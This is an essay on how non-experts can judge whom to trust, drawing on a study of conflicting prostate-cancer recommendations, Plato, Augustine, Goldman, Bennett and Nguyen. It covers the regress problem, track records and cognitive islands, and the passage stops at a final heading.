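# How a non-expert can identify a trustworthy source of judgement

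## What it is to hand over judgement

A person or group, the delegator, delegates a judgement by letting someone or something else, the delegate, settle a question for them. The delegate may be a doctor, a financial adviser, a court, a fixed rule or a machine. People mostly delegate because they lack the knowledge to judge for themselves, but picking a good delegate seems to require some of that knowledge. Philosophers have discussed this problem since Plato, and it now belongs to social epistemology, the study of how people come to know things through one another.

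A man in his early sixties has a biopsy that shows a cancer still confined to the prostate. A urologist advises him to have the gland removed. A radiation oncologist looks at the same results and advises radiation instead. Both doctors are well qualified, and he doesn't have the medical training to fault either of them.

Real patients end up in this position. Delaney, Sisco-Taylor and colleagues, in *Two Specialists, Two Recommendations* (2022), analysed recordings of 108 men with early prostate cancer who each saw a urologist and a radiation oncologist at a hospital in the American Midwest between 2010 and 2014. The two recommendations matched for only 33 of the men. Fourteen heard "surgery only" from the urologist and "radiation only" from the radiation oncologist. The 75 mismatches include 23 milder ones, in which one doctor favoured surgery and the other called surgery and radiation equally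 good. Still, the doctors tended to favour their own specialty's treatment. Urologists recommended surgery to 79% of the men and radiation to 31%, while radiation oncologists recommended surgery to 57% and radiation to 68%. Agreement was not significantly linked to the patient's age or tumour grade.

The man will not find out later which doctor was right, either. Delaney and colleagues cite evidence that ten-year survival does not differ between the treatments, so being alive in ten years will not show that either doctor was right, and he will never learn how the treatment he turned down would have gone. By contrast, a householder who hires someone to hang a gate may not know how to do it himself, but he can see whether the gate shuts. He has handed over a task and kept the ability to inspect the result. The man with two doctors wants to hand over the judgement of what should be done, and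 he has no comparable way to check it. The difference is one of degree, since a patient can tell that his wound has healed but not whether a better surgeon would have spared a nerve. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, the paper that set the terms of the modern debate, makes a similar rough distinction between people with unusual skills, such as violinists and billiards players, and "cognitive" experts, who have superior knowledge and can use it to answer new questions. The hard cases of delegation mostly concern cognitive experts.

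### Believing, following and authorising

The man can hand over more or less of his judgement. He can take the urologist's word that the cancer has not spread. He can go further and have the operation because she says he should. Or he can sign a document that lets his daughter choose for him if he becomes unable to choose.

Bennett (2020), in *Should I Do as I'm Told?*, names the first two. Epistemic trust is believing something because another person has said it is true. Recommendation trust is believing one should do something because another person has said so. He distinguishes both from practical trust, which means staking something important on how another person will act, as parents do when they leave a child with a babysitter. The same parents show epistemic trust if they believe the babysitter's account of the evening.

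Recommendation trust does not transfer power. Bennett (2022), in *Judging Expert Trustworthiness*, points out that a patient who accepts a treatment purely on the doctor's advice has still made the decision. The patient can still walk out on the morning of the operation. Authorising someone is different, and need not involve believing that they are right. Cotton-Barratt (2022), in *Deferring*, separates going along with people because they know better from going along with them because of an understanding that their view will prevail. Someone helping a friend to cook may cut the carrots the friend's way while still thinking another way better. Large projects depend on this second kind of deference, because the people working on them will never all agree about the design. Cotton-Barratt worries that people confuse the two and come to believe what they had only agreed to act on. This is an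 easy mistake to make with a boss, who often does know more about what needs doing.

Philosophers also disagree about how far believing an expert should go. Grundmann, in a chapter also titled *Experts*, holds that a layperson who has identified an expert is justified in deferring to the expert's judgement, whatever other reasons the layperson has. He notes the opposing view of Jennifer Lackey, who treats experts as advisers whose opinions carry great weight but which the listener still weighs against everything else. On Grundmann's view, the man with two doctors cannot defer until he has worked out which is the better expert, whereas on Lackey's he can start weighing their opinions at once, though he may not know how much weight to give each.

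### Advice and the values of the person advised

Someone can have good reason to believe an expert without having good reason to do as the expert recommends. Bennett shows why, using a principle from the philosopher John Hardwig. According to Hardwig, if A has good reason to think that B has good reason to believe a claim, then A has good reason to believe it too. For example, if a doctor reports that CPR saves 20 percent of people whose hearts stop outside hospital, a listener who knows she is competent and sincere may believe the figure without reading the research.

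The principle that worked for facts does not hold for recommendations. For example, the same doctor suggests that her patient sign a form telling medical staff not to attempt CPR. She has watched families suffer through failed attempts, and she expects that many patients who survive CPR would live only a few more days, in severe pain. These may be good reasons for her to think that he should sign. But if he holds that medicine should preserve life at all costs, he need not count them as reasons to sign at all, even outweighed ones. He can therefore agree that she has good reasons for her advice without having a good reason to take it.

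A second case, which Bennett adapts from the medical literature, involves no such clash of principle. A woman of 43 has breast cancer with no sign of spread. Her doctor explains the options, and she believes the explanation without checking it. The doctor then recommends surgery, radiation and chemotherapy, and warns that the chemotherapy will bring months of great discomfort. The woman has recently divorced and gone back to work to support herself. She may reasonably suspect that the doctor focused on minimising medical risk and hardly considered what losing those months would mean to her, but this gives her no reason to doubt the facts she was told.

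To give a good recommendation, an expert must know something about the delegator. Bennett's condition is that the delegator should believe the expert has good reasons to think the advice fits the delegator's values. The expert does not have to share those values. A surgeon who would accept any side effect for a small gain in safety can still give good advice to a patient who would not, if she knows this about him and takes it into account. It is also not enough for the advice to fit by coincidence. A patient who already knows which option suits him has not delegated the judgement when his doctor happens to name the same one.

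Cotton-Barratt observes that deferring to a better judge can lead to a worse decision when there is too much context to convey to the judge, or when the right answer has too much detail for the judge to convey back. He thinks this happens more with questions of what to do than with questions of fact. The person deferring may also have no clear preference to convey, as was true of 36% of the prostate patients in the study by Delaney and colleagues when the researchers first asked about treatments. A doctor cannot learn such a man's values just by asking which treatment he wants, so she would have to find out what he cares about in his daily life and work out which treatment serves it.

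One might object that none of this requires a second kind of trust, because the woman with breast cancer may just think that her doctor's expertise covers only medical facts. Bennett replies that many patients ask for a doctor's advice precisely because the doctor has guided others through the same choice, which makes it expert advice. Whether we call this a second kind of trust seems to matter little, because either way she needs evidence on a point that the doctor's medical knowledge does not settle.

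A stronger objection is that values also affect experts' factual claims. Epidemiologists who model an outbreak have to decide whether they would rather overestimate or underestimate infections, and they may not be able to decide this from the data alone. Bennett accepts this, and agrees that believing an expert can therefore require sharing some of their values. But he replies that the values relevant to believing experts can still differ from those relevant to following their recommendations. Someone may approve of cautious forecasting and yet think that the measures the forecasters recommend will do too much economic damage, or will suit office workers better than people in low-paid service jobs. This preserves the distinction, but it also means that delegators don't exclude the experts' values just by taking only facts from them.

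### Novices, experts and putative experts

Goldman uses "novice" to mean someone who has no opinions in a field, or too little confidence in those opinions to use them to judge between people who claim expertise there. The term is relative to a field and does not imply a lack of intelligence; the radiation oncologist is probably a novice in contract law. The delegator's problem differs from that of scientists assessing their colleagues, because a novice cannot compare an expert's views with her own opinions on the same subject, as a scientist can.

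Goldman defines an expert as someone who has more true beliefs in a field than the vast majority of people, or fewer false ones, or both. Someone could meet that standard just by avoiding a few popular errors, so he adds that an expert must also have a substantial number of true beliefs in absolute terms, though he leaves the threshold vague. An expert also needs the skill to reach true answers to new questions, not just a stock of memorised facts. In a weaker sense, someone who knows all the evidence and all the rival opinions in a field counts as an expert even if they are largely wrong about the main questions. Both of the man's doctors may well be experts in this weaker sense, but he needs one who is an expert in the stronger sense.

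All this describes what Goldman calls objective expertise. A reputational expert is someone many people believe to be an expert, correctly or not. An unrecognised genius has only the expertise, and a successful charlatan has only the reputation. A novice does not yet know whether someone who claims expertise has it, so Goldman speaks of "putative" experts.

The definition has its critics. Croce, in *On What It Takes to Be an Expert*, objects to counting people as experts for having few false beliefs. A herbalist who suspends judgement about everything in conventional medicine has no false beliefs about an experimental cancer drug, yet nobody would consult her about it over the oncologists testing it. Grundmann raises a harder case. Max knows no advanced mathematics, but his close friend is a world-famous mathematician who instantly answers any question Max passes on. Max can therefore acquire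 almost any number of true mathematical beliefs, but Grundmann denies that this makes him an expert, since he can do none of the mathematics himself. Goldman allows an expert to use outside apparatus and data banks, so it is not obvious whether his account would count Max as one. The case is less of a problem for someone delegating judgement, because Max will serve them well as long as his friend keeps answering, but anyone who treats the two as separate authorities will count one opinion twice.

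A rival approach defines experts by the service they can provide to others. Goldman himself, in *Expertise* (2016), proposes starting from the ability to help people, especially laypeople, answer difficult questions or carry out difficult tasks, and then asking what true beliefs or other mental states underlie that ability. Croce calls this a novice-oriented definition and prefers a research-oriented one, which defines experts as people who can contribute to the progress of their field. Grundmann rejects both because some experts cannot teach at all, and an expert on the origin and quality of wine may have no science to advance. The service definition describes what a delegator wants, but it does not separate knowing the answer from explaining it, and a doctor who explains badly may still choose the right treatment. The truth-based definition separates the two, but it makes expertise depend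 on truths that the delegator cannot check.

Goldman calls a statement esoteric for a novice if it belongs to the field of expertise and the novice cannot tell from personal knowledge whether it is true, and exoteric if he can. Some esoteric statements use vocabulary the novice does not understand. Others, such as "radiation would suit your tumour better", he understands but still cannot assess. An esoteric statement can also become exoteric. A patient who is told "You will be back at work within six weeks" cannot assess this on the day of the consultation, but by the seventh week he knows whether it was true. Most of the premises in an expert's argument are likely to be esoteric, which is why it can seem that only an expert could recognise an expert, though Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use.

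### Incompetence, bad faith and mere reliance

A delegate can fail by not knowing the answer, or by knowing it and saying something else. Evidence against one failure need not be evidence against the other. A diploma is some evidence that the urologist understands prostate cancer, but not that she would recommend against an operation she was due to be paid for. A fixed salary removes one motive for misleading the patient but doesn't make her more competent. Bennett gives the example of a classicist whom he would trust on Greek etymology but not on bicycle repair, though he would expect equally sincere answers on both. Some evidence bears on both failures, such as the discovery that a surgeon has been hiding a string of botched operations.

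An expert who is neither ignorant nor lying can still be sincerely biased. Goldman notes that interests can distort an expert's opinions, so that the expert honestly reports a view less likely to be accurate. The prostate specialists may be an example. Surveys done before the recorded visits had suggested that each specialty preferred its own treatment. One of the earliest, *Comparison of recommendations by urologists and radiation oncologists* (2000), drew replies from 504 urologists and 559 radiation oncologists. According to Delaney and colleagues, surveys have also found that the two groups differ in what they would choose for themselves, and in one survey most urologists believed that surgery gave better survival while most radiation oncologists thought the two treatments equal. A doctor who would choose for herself the treatment she recommends is probably not cheating her patients,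 but a patient who is satisfied that she is honest still knows little about whether she is right.

Trusting someone involves more than relying on them. Relying on a person means acting on the expectation that they will do a certain thing, whatever the basis for that expectation. A patient might rely on his surgeon to be careful because the hospital reviews every operation and she fears losing her licence. He need not think well of her, and if she is careless, he has wrongly predicted what she would do. If he trusts her, he counts on her competence and her good faith towards him, and he can fairly complain of betrayal if she knowingly puts her own interests first.

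People can also follow advice without trusting it. Bennett imagines a friend who recommends avoiding the M25, the motorway around London, because of the traffic. A driver who thinks the detour is no quicker might still take it to humour the friend, out of kindness because the friend has a phobia of traffic jams, or because the friend is intimidating. Similarly, a patient may agree to an operation without trusting the surgeon's advice, because he is afraid to argue.

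## The argument that only an expert can recognise an expert

The man with two doctors may well feel that only a third doctor could tell him which of them to believe. In Plato's *Charmides*, a dialogue from the fourth century BC, Socrates argues for something close to this. Critias, an Athenian aristocrat, has defined temperance, the virtue of self-control and good sense, as a "science of science", meaning knowledge of knowledge itself and of the lack of it. He and Socrates agree that it would be very useful if it let people tell who knows what. People would attempt only what they understood and leave everything else to those who understood it, and households and cities would run without error.

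Socrates grants for the moment that knowledge of knowledge could exist, and asks what someone could do with it. Its owner could tell that one thing is knowledge and another is not. But people know health through medicine, justice through politics, harmony through music and building through the builder's craft. Someone who had only knowledge of knowledge would therefore know that he knew something, without knowing what. If a stranger claimed to be a doctor, he could tell at most that the stranger had some kind of knowledge, which would also be true of a musician posing as a doctor.

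Socrates then asks how anyone could test a doctor. Medicine differs from other kinds of knowledge by its subject, health and disease, so the tester must find out whether what the doctor says about health and disease is true and whether what he does about them is right. Socrates and Critias agree that nobody could check either without knowing medicine, so the tester would have to be a doctor too. Someone with only knowledge of knowledge in general therefore can't tell a doctor who knows medicine from one who only "pretends or thinks he does". Even a shrewd judge of character would miss a quack who sincerely thinks he knows medicine. Only a fellow doctor can tell the difference, as craftsmen can usually judge others of their own craft.

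The argument's weak point is the claim that nobody without medical knowledge can check anything a doctor says or does. A patient can check whether he is back at work by the date the doctor promised, though Socrates could answer that a recovery doesn't show what caused it. Socrates also allows a smaller benefit, that someone with knowledge of knowledge might learn things more easily and question others more reliably about subjects he has learnt himself. General skill in questioning would then help only someone who already knew some of the subject.

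Plato may not have accepted the argument. Rasmussen (2006), in *Resolving Inconsistencies in Plato*, points out that in the *Apology* Plato presents Socrates' awareness of his own ignorance as something everyone should seek, while in the *Charmides* Socrates argues that such knowledge is neither possible nor useful. Rasmussen reads the refutation as a challenge to find what is wrong with the model of knowledge behind it. The idea that only an expert can recognise an expert also appears in an anecdote in Diogenes Laertius's *Vitae philosophorum*, a collection of lives of the philosophers. When Empedocles remarks that it is impossible to find a wise man, Xenophanes replies that this is natural, since it takes a wise man to recognise one.

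### Augustine's fool

Augustine applied the argument to religion in *On the Profit of Believing*, written in the 390s. He was writing to a friend drawn to the Manichees, a sect that promised to prove its teachings by reason and criticised the Catholic Church for asking people to believe first. Augustine divides people into the wise, who know God and man and live accordingly, and everyone else, whom he calls fools however clever they are. He argues that a fool does better to obey a wise man than to follow his own judgement, in religion even more than in farming or trade, and so has to find a wise man.

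Many people claim to be wise, and they disagree so deeply that at most one of them can be. According to Augustine, a fool cannot identify that person by any sign, because a sign is useful only to someone who already knows the thing it is a sign of. A poor man can learn to recognise gold by seeing other people's, but wisdom is visible only to the mind, and anyone who sees it already has it.

Socrates had considered only how to test a doctor at his work, whereas Augustine also tries to rule out indirect evidence. Augustine seems too strict about signs. If surgeons who frequently perform an operation lose fewer patients, a man who knows this can look for such a surgeon without understanding surgery. He needs to know only that the sign and the skill go together. But he will probably have learnt this from somebody else, and then he has to decide whom to believe about signs.

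Augustine answers that only God can remove the difficulty, by setting up an authority that fools can recognise. This authority moves them partly by miracles and partly by the number of its followers. Miracles appeal to the eyes, which fools use more readily than their minds, and a leper needs no wisdom to see that his skin has healed. But a cure is evidence that the healer can heal, and the fool wants to know whether the healer is right about God. The number of followers is even weaker evidence if most of them joined because others already had. Augustine concedes that authority can deceive people, but thinks it more wretched not to be moved by authority at all.

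### The four premises

In general form, the regress argument has these premises:

- P1: To delegate a judgement well, other than by luck, a delegator needs good reason to think the delegate reliable.
- P2: That reason must come either from assessing the delegate's work or from someone else's word.
- P3: Assessing the work takes the competence that the delegator lacks.
- P4: Relying on someone else's word is itself a delegation, so P1 applies to it too.

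P1 mentions luck because the man with two doctors might toss a coin and get the better one, but he would have no reason to expect the same result next time. P3 is what Socrates said about medicine. If it is true, the man cannot compare the two doctors' reasoning, and by P2 he has to rely on somebody's word. Say he asks his family doctor, who tells him the urologist is excellent. He has now delegated the choice of a delegate, and he needs good reason to think his family doctor is reliable about urologists. He can't get it by assessing her past recommendations, because he would have to know which urologists were good. So he needs another person's word about her.

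The family doctor may be good at choosing between urologists without being one herself, because she sees how patients are doing when they come back from each of them. The argument still holds as long as the man cannot check whether she has this skill.

### Where the chain of recommendations can go

So far the premises establish only that each recommendation needs another to support it. The conclusion that a novice can delegate well only by luck also requires showing that no chain of recommendations could supply a good reason. Such a chain can go on forever, form a circle, or stop at someone whose word the novice accepts without support.

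Ancient sceptics had names for all three. In *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, written around AD 200, Sextus Empiricus lists five "modes", patterns of argument meant to lead people to suspend judgement. They include infinite regress, circular reasoning and "hypothesis", which means simply assuming something. The first mode is unresolved disagreement, the problem the patient started with.

If the chain goes on forever, each person's word is supported only by the next person's, so no one's word is ever independently supported. In practice the man runs out of time or acquaintances first. In a circle, the family doctor vouches for the urologist and the urologist vouches for the family doctor. This tells the man little, because quacks could vouch for one another just as warmly. If he also knows something from outside the circle, for example that the family doctor spotted his wife's appendicitis after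 two colleagues had missed it, he has some reason to listen to her, and so some reason to listen to the urologist she recommends. If he instead takes his brother-in-law's word and asks no further, his stopping point is unsupported. His neighbour could do the same with someone who recommends radiation, and neither could give the other a reason to change his mind.

In another work, Sextus ties the recognition of experts to the larger problem of the criterion. *Anacharsis in der Diskussion über das Kriterion der Wahrheit* (Meins 2017) analyses the passage. Sextus attributes the argument to Anacharsis, a legendary Scythian sage, who says that neither a layman nor an expert in a different craft can judge an expert. That leaves a fellow expert, but he is also under judgement, because someone has to decide whether he is fit to judge. This argument goes further than Plato's, which allowed that doctors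 can judge other doctors.

Sextus then applies the same reasoning to the criterion of truth, the supposed standard for telling what is true from what is false. Anyone who proposes a criterion has to show that it is a good one. They can use the criterion itself, which is circular, or a different one, which needs a further criterion in turn. Meins thinks Sextus chose his speaker as a joke. Some of the philosophers Sextus was attacking held that the wise man is himself the criterion, so Sextus has the proverbial wise man deny that there is one.

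A non-expert deciding whom to trust has a smaller problem than a sceptic, who doubts every standard at once, including eyesight. A patient can rely on what he sees, remembers and works out in everyday life, without first settling whether eyesight itself needs a justification. If a chain of recommendations reaches something he can judge in those ways, the chain has support.

He is worse off in another respect. Sextus wanted people to suspend judgement, but a man with cancer who does so goes untreated, which is one of the options he was supposed to be judging. According to Meins, the sceptics advised people to follow the rules and customs of their own society. For the patient this would probably mean seeing whichever doctor people usually see, and he would again be stopping at an assumption he hasn't supported.

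### The same argument about a procedure

Suppose the hospital tries to spare him the choice by replacing the specialists' advice with a scoring rule. A nurse enters his age, his tumour grade and his answers to some questions about side effects, and the rule selects a treatment. He no longer has to compare two people, but he still needs good reason to think the rule reliable. He could assess its design himself, but he would need to know oncology and statistics to judge why tumour grade counts for three points and age for one. Or he could take the hospital's word that the rule is good, but then he needs a reason to think the hospital a good judge of rules. If the hospital replies that an independent board approved the design, he needs a reason to trust the board's judgement, and that of whoever appointed it.

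Still, a fixed rule has some advantages over a doctor. It always gives the same answer to the same inputs, so one careful assessment of the rule could serve many patients. Researchers could also test it on the records of past patients. And it earns no fee from surgery, although its designers might. Assessing a rule therefore takes less work per patient and is perhaps easier to do well. But somebody still has to do it, and old records help only if somebody knows which treatment would have suited those patients best. For early prostate cancer, that is hard to establish even after ten years.

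### Whether money can buy a way out

John Wentworth (2020), in *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth*, argues that rich and powerful people do not escape the regress, even though they can hire almost anyone. There is probably some order a president of the United States could give that would raise the country's GDP, and there may be people who know which order it is. But the president cannot distinguish them from the millions who wrongly claim to know, some of whom believe their own claims. Wentworth thinks Jeff Bezos has the same problem with finding a cure for cancer.

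Wentworth's historical example is Louis XV of France, who died of smallpox in May 1774. In the same year Benjamin Jesty, a dairy farmer in Dorset, protected his wife and two children against the disease. He scratched their arms and rubbed in pus from a cow with cowpox, a mild infection that dairy workers believed gave immunity to smallpox. Wentworth argues that wealth could not buy Jesty's knowledge, because thousands of humoral doctors, faith healers and others would also have offered to protect the king, and he could not have told which method worked.

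A delegator with money can hear from more candidates and consult more referees, but he still can't assess the candidates' work or tell which referees to believe. A large reward may make things worse by attracting pretenders. He could pay for lessons and become an expert himself, but then he has to choose a teacher, and people who sell bad remedies also sell courses in how to make them. Wentworth compares this to making ammonia from tons of nitrogen and a few grams of hydrogen. Adding more nitrogen won't produce more ammonia, because there is too little hydrogen.

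But Louis did not need to understand why a remedy worked if he could pay for a trial and count who caught smallpox. Other rulers did roughly this with inoculation, an older and riskier method in which doctors deliberately infected people with smallpox material to give them a milder case. According to the historian Michael Bennett's *Fire with Fire* (2020), European princes and nobles often sponsored trials on children in charitable institutions before accepting inoculation. This was a grim way to use poor children, but it gave the sponsors evidence they could understand without medical training. Cowpox went through a similar test in 1796. According to a *London Review of Books* review of *The Great Inoculator*, the physician Edward Jenner infected an eight-year-old boy with cowpox and then repeatedly exposed him to smallpox, with no effect.

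This makes smallpox an awkward example for Wentworth, since it is easy to see who has caught it. The king's safety also didn't depend on finding one farmer. After a long and bitter debate, the Paris Faculty of Medicine granted inoculation partial toleration in 1768 (Hektoen International, 2021). Catherine the Great of Russia had herself inoculated that October and, according to Michael Bennett, later promoted the practice. Louis XVI was inoculated after Louis XV died. Louis XV therefore faced a dispute between qualified doctors over a method that other courts had already tried, which put him closer to the position of the man with two doctors than Wentworth suggests. Jesty had little evidence to show anyone in May 1774, because the best evidence for his method came later, as his family stayed well through further outbreaks.

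Wentworth could answer that testing takes judgement too. The king would have had to decide which of a thousand remedies were worth a trial, and he would have needed someone to make sure that nobody had rigged the trials. A test can also measure the wrong thing. A man who can open every lock on the market has proved that he understands locks, but if an owner hires him to secure a building, burglars may still get in through a window. And some results arrive too late to guide the choice. Bezos could tell whether a five-year programme had cured cancer patients only after he had paid for it.

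So wealth helps where the delegator knows what to test and can interpret the result, but P3 was already false in those cases. A rich delegator can then pay for checks that a poorer person could interpret just as well but could not afford. A reader commenting on the essay distinguishes a strong claim in it, that knowledge is the most common or only obstacle beyond some level of wealth, from the weaker claim that things money cannot buy can become the obstacle. The story of Louis and Jesty supports at most the weaker claim.

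### Which premise to deny

Anyone who thinks that novices can choose well has to reject at least one of the premises. People who judge by visible results reject P3, the claim that assessing the work takes the competence one lacks. In the *Politics*, Aristotle considers the objection that only a physician can judge whom to employ as a physician, and that ordinary citizens are therefore unfit to choose their magistrates. He replies in part that the maker is not always the best judge of the product. The person who lives in a house judges it better than the builder, and a ship's pilot judges a rudder better than the carpenter. This reply works less well for medicine, and it fails in what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls cognitive islands, fields that have no test whose results outsiders can understand and no link to a field that has one.

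P3 also fails when checking an answer is easier than finding it. Suppose a man cannot tell red from green, and a friend claims that two balls that look identical to him are different colours. He can hold them behind his back, toss a coin to decide whether to swap them, then show them again and ask her whether he did. If she were only guessing, she would have about a one in a thousand chance of being right ten times in a row. If she is right all ten times, he has good evidence that she can see a difference he can't, though he still doesn't know which ball is red.

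Others deny P2 and hold that a novice can use some signs of expertise without assessing the work or taking anyone's word. One such sign would be that an adviser earns the same whichever option the client takes, if the client can see this for himself. A diploma is a less clear example, since it is largely a university's word, and the novice needs some reason to think the university is a good judge.

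Denying P1 means accepting that trust can be reasonable without prior evidence that the other person is reliable. John Hardwig argues that trust in experts has to be partly blind. Augustine observes that people could have no friends if they believed nothing they could not prove, and that children love their parents on the word of mothers and midwives. Anyone who denies P1 has to explain why such trust is more than luck when it turns out well.

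The remaining possibility is to stop the regress at P4, with a process that a novice can see is reliable without having expertise. When two children share a cake and one cuts while the other chooses, neither needs to know how to measure a slice or find a third person to vouch for the rule. If a process for selecting doctors were as easy to understand, a novice who relied on its choice would still be delegating, but he would have his own reason to think the process reliable and would not need to ask anyone else.

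Competence is also all or nothing in all four premises. Augustine says outright that everyone is either a fool or wise, and in a later note on *On the Profit of Believing* he exempts only those too young to use reason. Aristotle's earlier view is better, because besides the people who prepare medicines and those who prescribe them, he recognises a third group who understand medicine but never practise it, and he lets them judge too. A patient who has read about his disease for a month may notice when one of his doctors avoids a question, even though he is not a doctor himself.

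If competence comes in degrees, a chain of recommendations loses reliability gradually. Suppose half the people who might recommend a surgeon are honest, and name the better of two surgeons nine times in ten. The other half take money from the worse surgeon and name him nine times in ten. A patient who can't tell the honest from the paid ends up with the better surgeon half the time. If he can pick an honest recommender seven times in ten, he gets the better surgeon 66% of the time (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1). If he has to find the recommender through another person of the same kind, the figure falls to 63%, and with five people in the chain it is 57%. That is still better than chance, but he would do best to start from someone he can judge well and keep the chain short.

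## When outsiders can see an expert's results

According to P3, assessing a delegate's work takes the competence that the delegator lacks. Goldman thinks novices can often get round this, because esoteric statements can become exoteric. His example is a prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. For ordinary people in 2000 this was esoteric, and they could only have guessed whether it was true. On the day, anyone on the street in Santa Fe will be able to tell.

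A non-expert can't wait until 2130 to check an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse that year, but he can check her past predictions. If she has repeatedly named the right day and place, he can infer that she has some reliable way of predicting eclipses, even if he never learns what it is. Similarly, a driver who has no idea how to fix a car that won't start can see that a mechanic was right if she names a remedy, applies it and the car starts.

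Track records could therefore support a chain of recommendations, which the regress argument left without support. Goldman argues that once novices have verified a few experts by their track records, they can reasonably infer that the people those experts trained or recommend are competent too. He admits that novices can only occasionally find the records they need. A juror who hears two expert witnesses disagree, for example, can't leave the courtroom to look up their past cases. Still, he thinks track records may be the best of his five kinds of evidence.

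Nguyen points out in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* that a useful test of expertise doesn't have to involve predictions or other statements. An axe-thrower, for example, can prove her skill by hitting a target. The novice only needs to be able to recognise the result as a success.

### Lucky records

A perfect record can come from guessing. Suppose 1,000 people each make ten yes/no predictions about the stock market by tossing a coin. Each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, so we should expect about one perfect record among them. Now add ten experts who are each right 90% of the time. Each has about a 35% chance of a perfect record (0.9 to the power of 10), so we should expect about 3.5 perfect records from them. About 78% of the expected perfect records then belong to experts. With only one expert instead of ten, that share falls to about 26%, and a novice who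 hires someone with a perfect record will probably get a lucky guesser.

The same record can therefore be good evidence in one field and poor evidence in another, depending on how many people are guessing. A novice often won't know how many there are, and will tend to underestimate the number because people who guessed right only four times out of ten don't advertise their records.

A longer record helps a great deal. Over twenty predictions, the 1,000 guessers should produce only about 0.001 perfect records on average, so even if there is just one expert, a perfect record is almost certainly hers. But she will get all twenty right only 12% of the time, so a novice who insists on perfection will usually miss her. He would do better to accept anyone with at least 18 right. She then qualifies about 68% of the time and accounts for about 77% of the expected qualifying records.

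Goldman also answers the worry about luck by pointing out that many questions have far more than two possible answers. Guessing right on ten questions with four equally plausible answers each is as hard as guessing right on twenty yes/no questions. A doctor chooses among tens of thousands of medicines, and the engineers who first landed a spacecraft on the moon chose among indefinitely many series of steps. The landing is very strong evidence of expertise, since almost any other series of steps would have failed. A patient's recovery is weaker evidence than the number of medicines suggests, because if the patient was going to recover anyway, nearly all the other medicines would have seemed to work too.

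### Whether the repair was needed

Even a long and genuine record may not bear on the delegator's question. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, describes a mechanic who replaces a car's brake pads. If the new pads work well, that is evidence that she is good at replacing brake pads, but not that the old ones needed replacing. The driver could ask his friends how often their mechanics recommend new pads, but the friends may live on flatter roads or brake less often. A fair comparison would require a large sample of drivers assigned to mechanics at random.

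Sometimes there is an easier check. For example, a driver whose brake pads have been replaced could ask for the old ones and compare their thickness with the minimum given in the car's manual. Buyers of credence goods have no such check, even after the purchase.

The man with two doctors is in much the same position as the driver. His urologist could tell him how many of her patients had serious complications. This might help him choose between her and another urologist, provided she doesn't simply operate on healthier men, but he still wouldn't know whether he should have an operation.

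Levy's more serious objection concerns lasting public disputes, in which the two sides can't agree on what has already happened. Lockdowns probably prevented many deaths from Covid, but they probably also slowed the economy and did psychological harm through isolation, and all these effects are hard to measure. Researchers still dispute how the 2008 recession affected mortality. One estimate links it to at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America, and another to more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. Yet other evidence suggests that deaths from all causes tend to fall during a recession. If experts can't agree on how many people a past recession killed, a novice can hardly use the answer to grade their predictions. In other disputes, one side deliberately obscures the record. Climate contrarians, for example, claim that scientists manipulated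 the temperature data.

Levy concludes that people mostly use track records to extend trust they already have. In the climate debate, people accept the account of the record given by whichever side they already trust, mainstream scientists or contrarians, and neither group has to be more careless than the other. He adds that when a record is easy to read, people have usually used it already, so disputes about such things don't last.

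This seems right about lasting disputes, but those are the ones that visible results failed to settle, so we can learn little from them about how well visible results work elsewhere. Levy himself accepts that it makes sense to prefer a mechanic with a better record of repairs. And a question that most people settled long ago may still be open for someone new to it. A person brought up to distrust astronomers can watch an eclipse begin when they said it would, without having to trust them first.

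### Obvious and subtle fields

Track records are more useful in some fields than in others. Nguyen explains this with two distinctions. A field is obvious if an average adult can recognise its successes, and subtle if not. Obviousness is a matter of degree, since checking an accountant's work may take a little algebra. A field is linked if it is connected to another field whose results outsiders can judge, and isolated if it isn't.

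Skill at axe-throwing is very easy for an outsider to judge. They can ask the supposed expert to hit a distant target, then to repeat the throw a few times to rule out luck.

An outsider can judge aeronautical engineering only as a whole. He can barely understand what an individual engineer says about aircraft, let alone assess it. But planes rarely crash, and Nguyen takes this as a reason to trust the profession's own standards, which gives an engineer's licence and peer-reviewed papers some weight. The outsider depends on other people for news of crashes, but those people don't have to be engineers. A lack of crash reports is also some evidence that planes are safe. Nguyen borrows an example from the philosopher Sanford Goldberg, who knows that no meteor hit a major city yesterday because somebody would have told him by now.

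A profession's results are weaker evidence about its individual members, though. Safe flights are evidence that the aviation industry catches most serious mistakes, but a mediocre engineer could keep her licence for years if her colleagues caught her mistakes.

An outsider can't tell a good result in particle physics from a bad one, but nuclear engineers rely on the physicists' work, and anyone can see whether a reactor runs or a bomb explodes. He can trust the engineers because of what they have built, and the physicists because the engineers depend on them. The philosopher Philip Kitcher calls this check "indirect calibration". It only supports the physics that the engineers use. A working reactor is good evidence that physicists understand how nuclei split, but weak evidence for their claims about particles that exist for a tiny fraction of a second in an accelerator.

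Morality may be both subtle and isolated. Good moral judgement produces good recommendations, but a person with bad moral judgement wouldn't recognise them as good. No other field seems to depend on moral conclusions the way engineering depends on physics. An adviser might correctly predict that a friend will forgive a lie, but this is evidence that she understands the friend, and the lie may still have been wrong. In *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, Lackey quotes the philosopher Sarah McGrath's observation that there is no independent check on moral expertise, meaning no way of telling who is right that isn't itself seriously disputed.

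Philosophers' own opinions can't substitute for results that outsiders can see. In *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, a survey of 4,087 philosophers from 96 countries, the vast majority said they believed in moral expertise and thought that philosophical training helps people acquire it. But they disagreed about what a philosopher's moral expertise consists of. Even if they had agreed, outsiders would have had only philosophers' word for it.

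Fields that are both subtle and isolated are cognitive islands, where a person already needs some expertise to evaluate the experts. Nguyen doesn't claim to prove that any field is a perfect island, but he thinks morality and art are the most likely candidates, and he suspects that literary theory, philosophy and perhaps macroeconomics are islands too. He calls near-islands cognitive swamps. High-end finance may have been one for a while before the mortgage crash, because outsiders found it so hard to check.

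The philosopher Elijah Millgram goes further and argues that every academic discipline is at least subtle. According to Nguyen, Millgram's evidence is that a university dean has to rely on each department to judge its job candidates, and even the department's members often count a candidate's peer-reviewed publications rather than assess the work themselves. This is good evidence that outsiders struggle to assess individual scholars. But it doesn't show that they can't assess a discipline, since a dean who can't follow a civil engineer's papers can still see that bridges stay up.

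### Whether advice is useless on an island

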